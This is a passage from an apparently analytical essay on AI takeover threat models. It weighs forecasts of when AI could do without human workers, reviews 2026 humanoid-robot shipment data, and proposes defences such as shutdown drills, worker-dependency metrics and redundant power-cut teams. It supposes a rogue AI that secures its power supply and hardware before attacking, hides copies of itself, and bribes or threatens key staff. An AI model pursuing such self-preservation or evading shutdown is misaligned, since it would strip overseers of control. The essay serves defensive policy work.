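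Cotra also finds it hard to give a very low probability to the nanotechnology route, which might use partly biological machines. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably figure something out, but that it might take decades. If Cotra is right, slow progress in humanoid robots is only partly reassuring.

Lee thinks his society of AI-directed workers could be possible a decade or more before full automation, so his median for full automation implies that it is at most forty years away. If Cotra's ten-year estimate for the robots is right, the gap must be shorter than a decade, because a full decade would make such a society possible at about the present, which is clearly too early.

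A forecast of self-sufficiency is therefore more useful if robotics advances quickly. In Cotra's scenario, all three dates could fall within a few years of one another, so governments could use a forecast of the last to judge roughly when to worry. In Lee's scenario, an AI might be able to rule for decades while still needing human workers, so a government that planned around his fifty-year median could act decades too late.

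### How many robots companies are making

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year, almost four times as many as a year earlier.

Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites 19,100 from another research firm and more than 30,000 from an industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) gives the highest figure, more than 40,000, and quotes the head of a Chinese industry body. Industry bodies may prefer broad definitions of a humanoid.

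Even the lowest count is higher than the total for 2025, which was about 16,000 according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. The growth has surprised forecasters. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026, a different Liao).

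Most of these robots aren't doing jobs that an AI would need done. Counterpoint Research finds that over 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, together about 4,000 robots in six months. IDC (2026), another market research firm, puts more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

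AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoid robots, had built 20,000 by September, but industry insiders quoted in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) warned that mass production is not the final goal. I think the evidence should move Lee only a little towards Cotra, because he was imagining robots cheap and reliable enough to do most tasks despite poor hands, and shipment figures don't show how often robots break or who repairs them.

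Specialised robots are far more common, and their installations are growing much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which means growth of less than 8% a year. Lee expects machines like these to keep working alongside people.

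Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. IDC forecasts a little over 510,000 for 2030, but that figure is for the market it expects, not for this scenario.

The tightest bottleneck is the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production would support about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used them. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

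If production reached 10 million robots a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, manufacturers would build another 100 million by the end of 2033, six years after the breakthrough. If production reached only 3 million a year and then doubled every two years, they would reach that number in 2038, about ten years after the breakthrough.

Lee's range for mass production starts at ten years, so most of his fifty-year median must come from the earlier work of making robots capable and durable enough, rather than from building factories. Denain and Rivière assume fairly simple hands, and say that very dexterous ones could triple the number of reducers in each robot. They also leave out robots that help build other robots, which would eventually speed up production.

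### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which people can't regain control of an AI. It would probably come well before the AI killed people on a large scale. An AI that wanted to survive would first secure its power supply, hardware and repairs, because attacking earlier would give every government a reason to fight it while they could still win.

Some people who make this argument expect human leverage to end after AI has hundreds of thousands of human-level robots working in factories, or after it has invented nanotechnology. However, AI might need much less to start rebuilding industry. One suggestion is a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen human-level robots. These estimates are too far apart for any particular number of robots to serve as a safe limit.

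Human leverage could end even without robots. If an AI's copies were out of reach and its surveillance could stop any strike, people might be unable to regain control even though the AI still needed them. Their only remaining option might be to wreck the power grid and accept the famine that followed. Threatening this would give them leverage only if the AI believed they would do it.

Either way, mass killing would come too late to serve as a warning. An AI that expected people to discover it might risk an early attack, but governments can't count on a rogue AI being that desperate.

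People might also pass the point without noticing. Cotra thinks it will be hard to tell when AIs can first do AI research alone, because no company would hand over its research to AIs that could barely manage it. For the same reason, it will likely be hard to tell when AIs can first run power stations and fabs alone.

### What governments could measure

Cotra proposes counting the people AIs still need. This is the most useful single measure for anyone who thinks full automation is what matters, but so far the count is only her guess of tens of millions.

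Because the number depends on the period considered, a government could publish separate figures for a day, a month, a year and a decade, along with the time an AI would need to replace each group of workers. Five hundred people whom an AI could not replace for five years might provide more leverage than a million it could replace with robots in a week.

Cotra would also like graphs of how good robot hands are getting and how fast companies are making humanoids. She wants to know whether somebody could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which usually falls as production grows. If not, engineers are still missing some knowledge, and it is harder to predict when they will gain it.

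Lee would watch the price of humanoid robots and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced rapidly but there were still very few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra disagrees, because specialised machines could also take over much of the work. A government could settle some of this by asking chipmakers and power companies which tasks people still do.

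Anyone more worried about recruited humans would measure other things, such as whether AIs can get money or power illicitly. One proposal is an organisation that tests this, for example by having an AI try to open a bank account, and then warns the bank. Governments could also check whether companies that rent out servers know who their customers are. Cotra notes that an AI attempting a takeover soon would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of that effort.

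Governments could also hold shutdown drills, in which a developer would have to find and stop every copy of a model within a fixed time, including those running on other companies' computers. A drill wouldn't find copies that a rogue AI had hidden, but it would expose a serious problem if the developer needed a week to stop the copies it knew about.

| Measure | Recent figure | Which date it helps to estimate |
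| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 | 19,100 to more than 40,000 | When AI no longer needs people |
| Industrial robots in operation | 5 million | When AI no longer needs people |
| People needed to sustain current AIs | Tens of millions, a guess | When AI no longer needs people |
| Time to stop every known copy of a model | No standard figure | When people can't switch it off |
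| Time for governments and workers to organise a refusal | No standard figure | When people can't refuse together |

The best figures are about robots, because companies sell robots and analysts count them. A government relying on existing data would therefore learn much more about when AI might outlive humanity than about whether officials could still switch an AI off.

### Keeping human jobs in the loop

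A government could try to preserve human leverage by requiring people to do certain jobs. The rule would help only if those people were hard to replace. If a fab had to employ 50 technicians but also kept 50 capable robots in storage, a rogue AI could replace the technicians as soon as they refused to work.

If some workers really were hard to replace, a far-sighted AI would have a strong reason not to kill everyone. Their jobs would also preserve the skills people would need to run industry without AI, and put them where they might notice something wrong. But the AI's dependence on these workers wouldn't protect people if it kept the workers under its control or didn't care about its own survival, and it wouldn't expose a hidden AI that paid them through an ordinary company.

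The rule might cost companies little if Lee is right, because they would want people in many of these jobs anyway. If Cotra is right, it would become expensive just when it started to matter. CSIS warns that shortages of skilled labour could delay data centres and leave capital idle. In its high-demand scenario, the United States would have to expand its apprenticeship programmes by at least 50% by 2030. Companies short of electricians have a strong reason to automate the work the rule would protect.

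A country that kept the jobs might also fall behind one that didn't, and an AI would need a closed loop in only one place. The main countries that make chips and robots would therefore have to agree to the rule. They could also agree to limit the number or abilities of robots. An AI would then need longer to replace people, but the countries would give up a lot of useful labour.

The best jobs to protect are those in which a refusal would take effect quickly and harm few other people. Staff who control power and cooling at data centres fit this description better than miners or chip engineers do. But an AI could more easily bribe or threaten a small team.

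More than one team could have the ability to cut the power on its own. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of capturing any given team. With three independent teams, its chance of capturing all of them is only 0.8%. But mistaken shutdowns would become more common. If each team had a 5% chance of wrongly cutting the power in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 14%.

Staff with a working switch might still hesitate to use it if hospitals and farms depended on the AI. Smith wants people to work on protecting agriculture from software failures. Governments could require manual controls on farm machinery, store more food and pay some programmers to practise repairing the code without AI. These measures would let people hold out longer, and a country could adopt them without waiting for others to agree.
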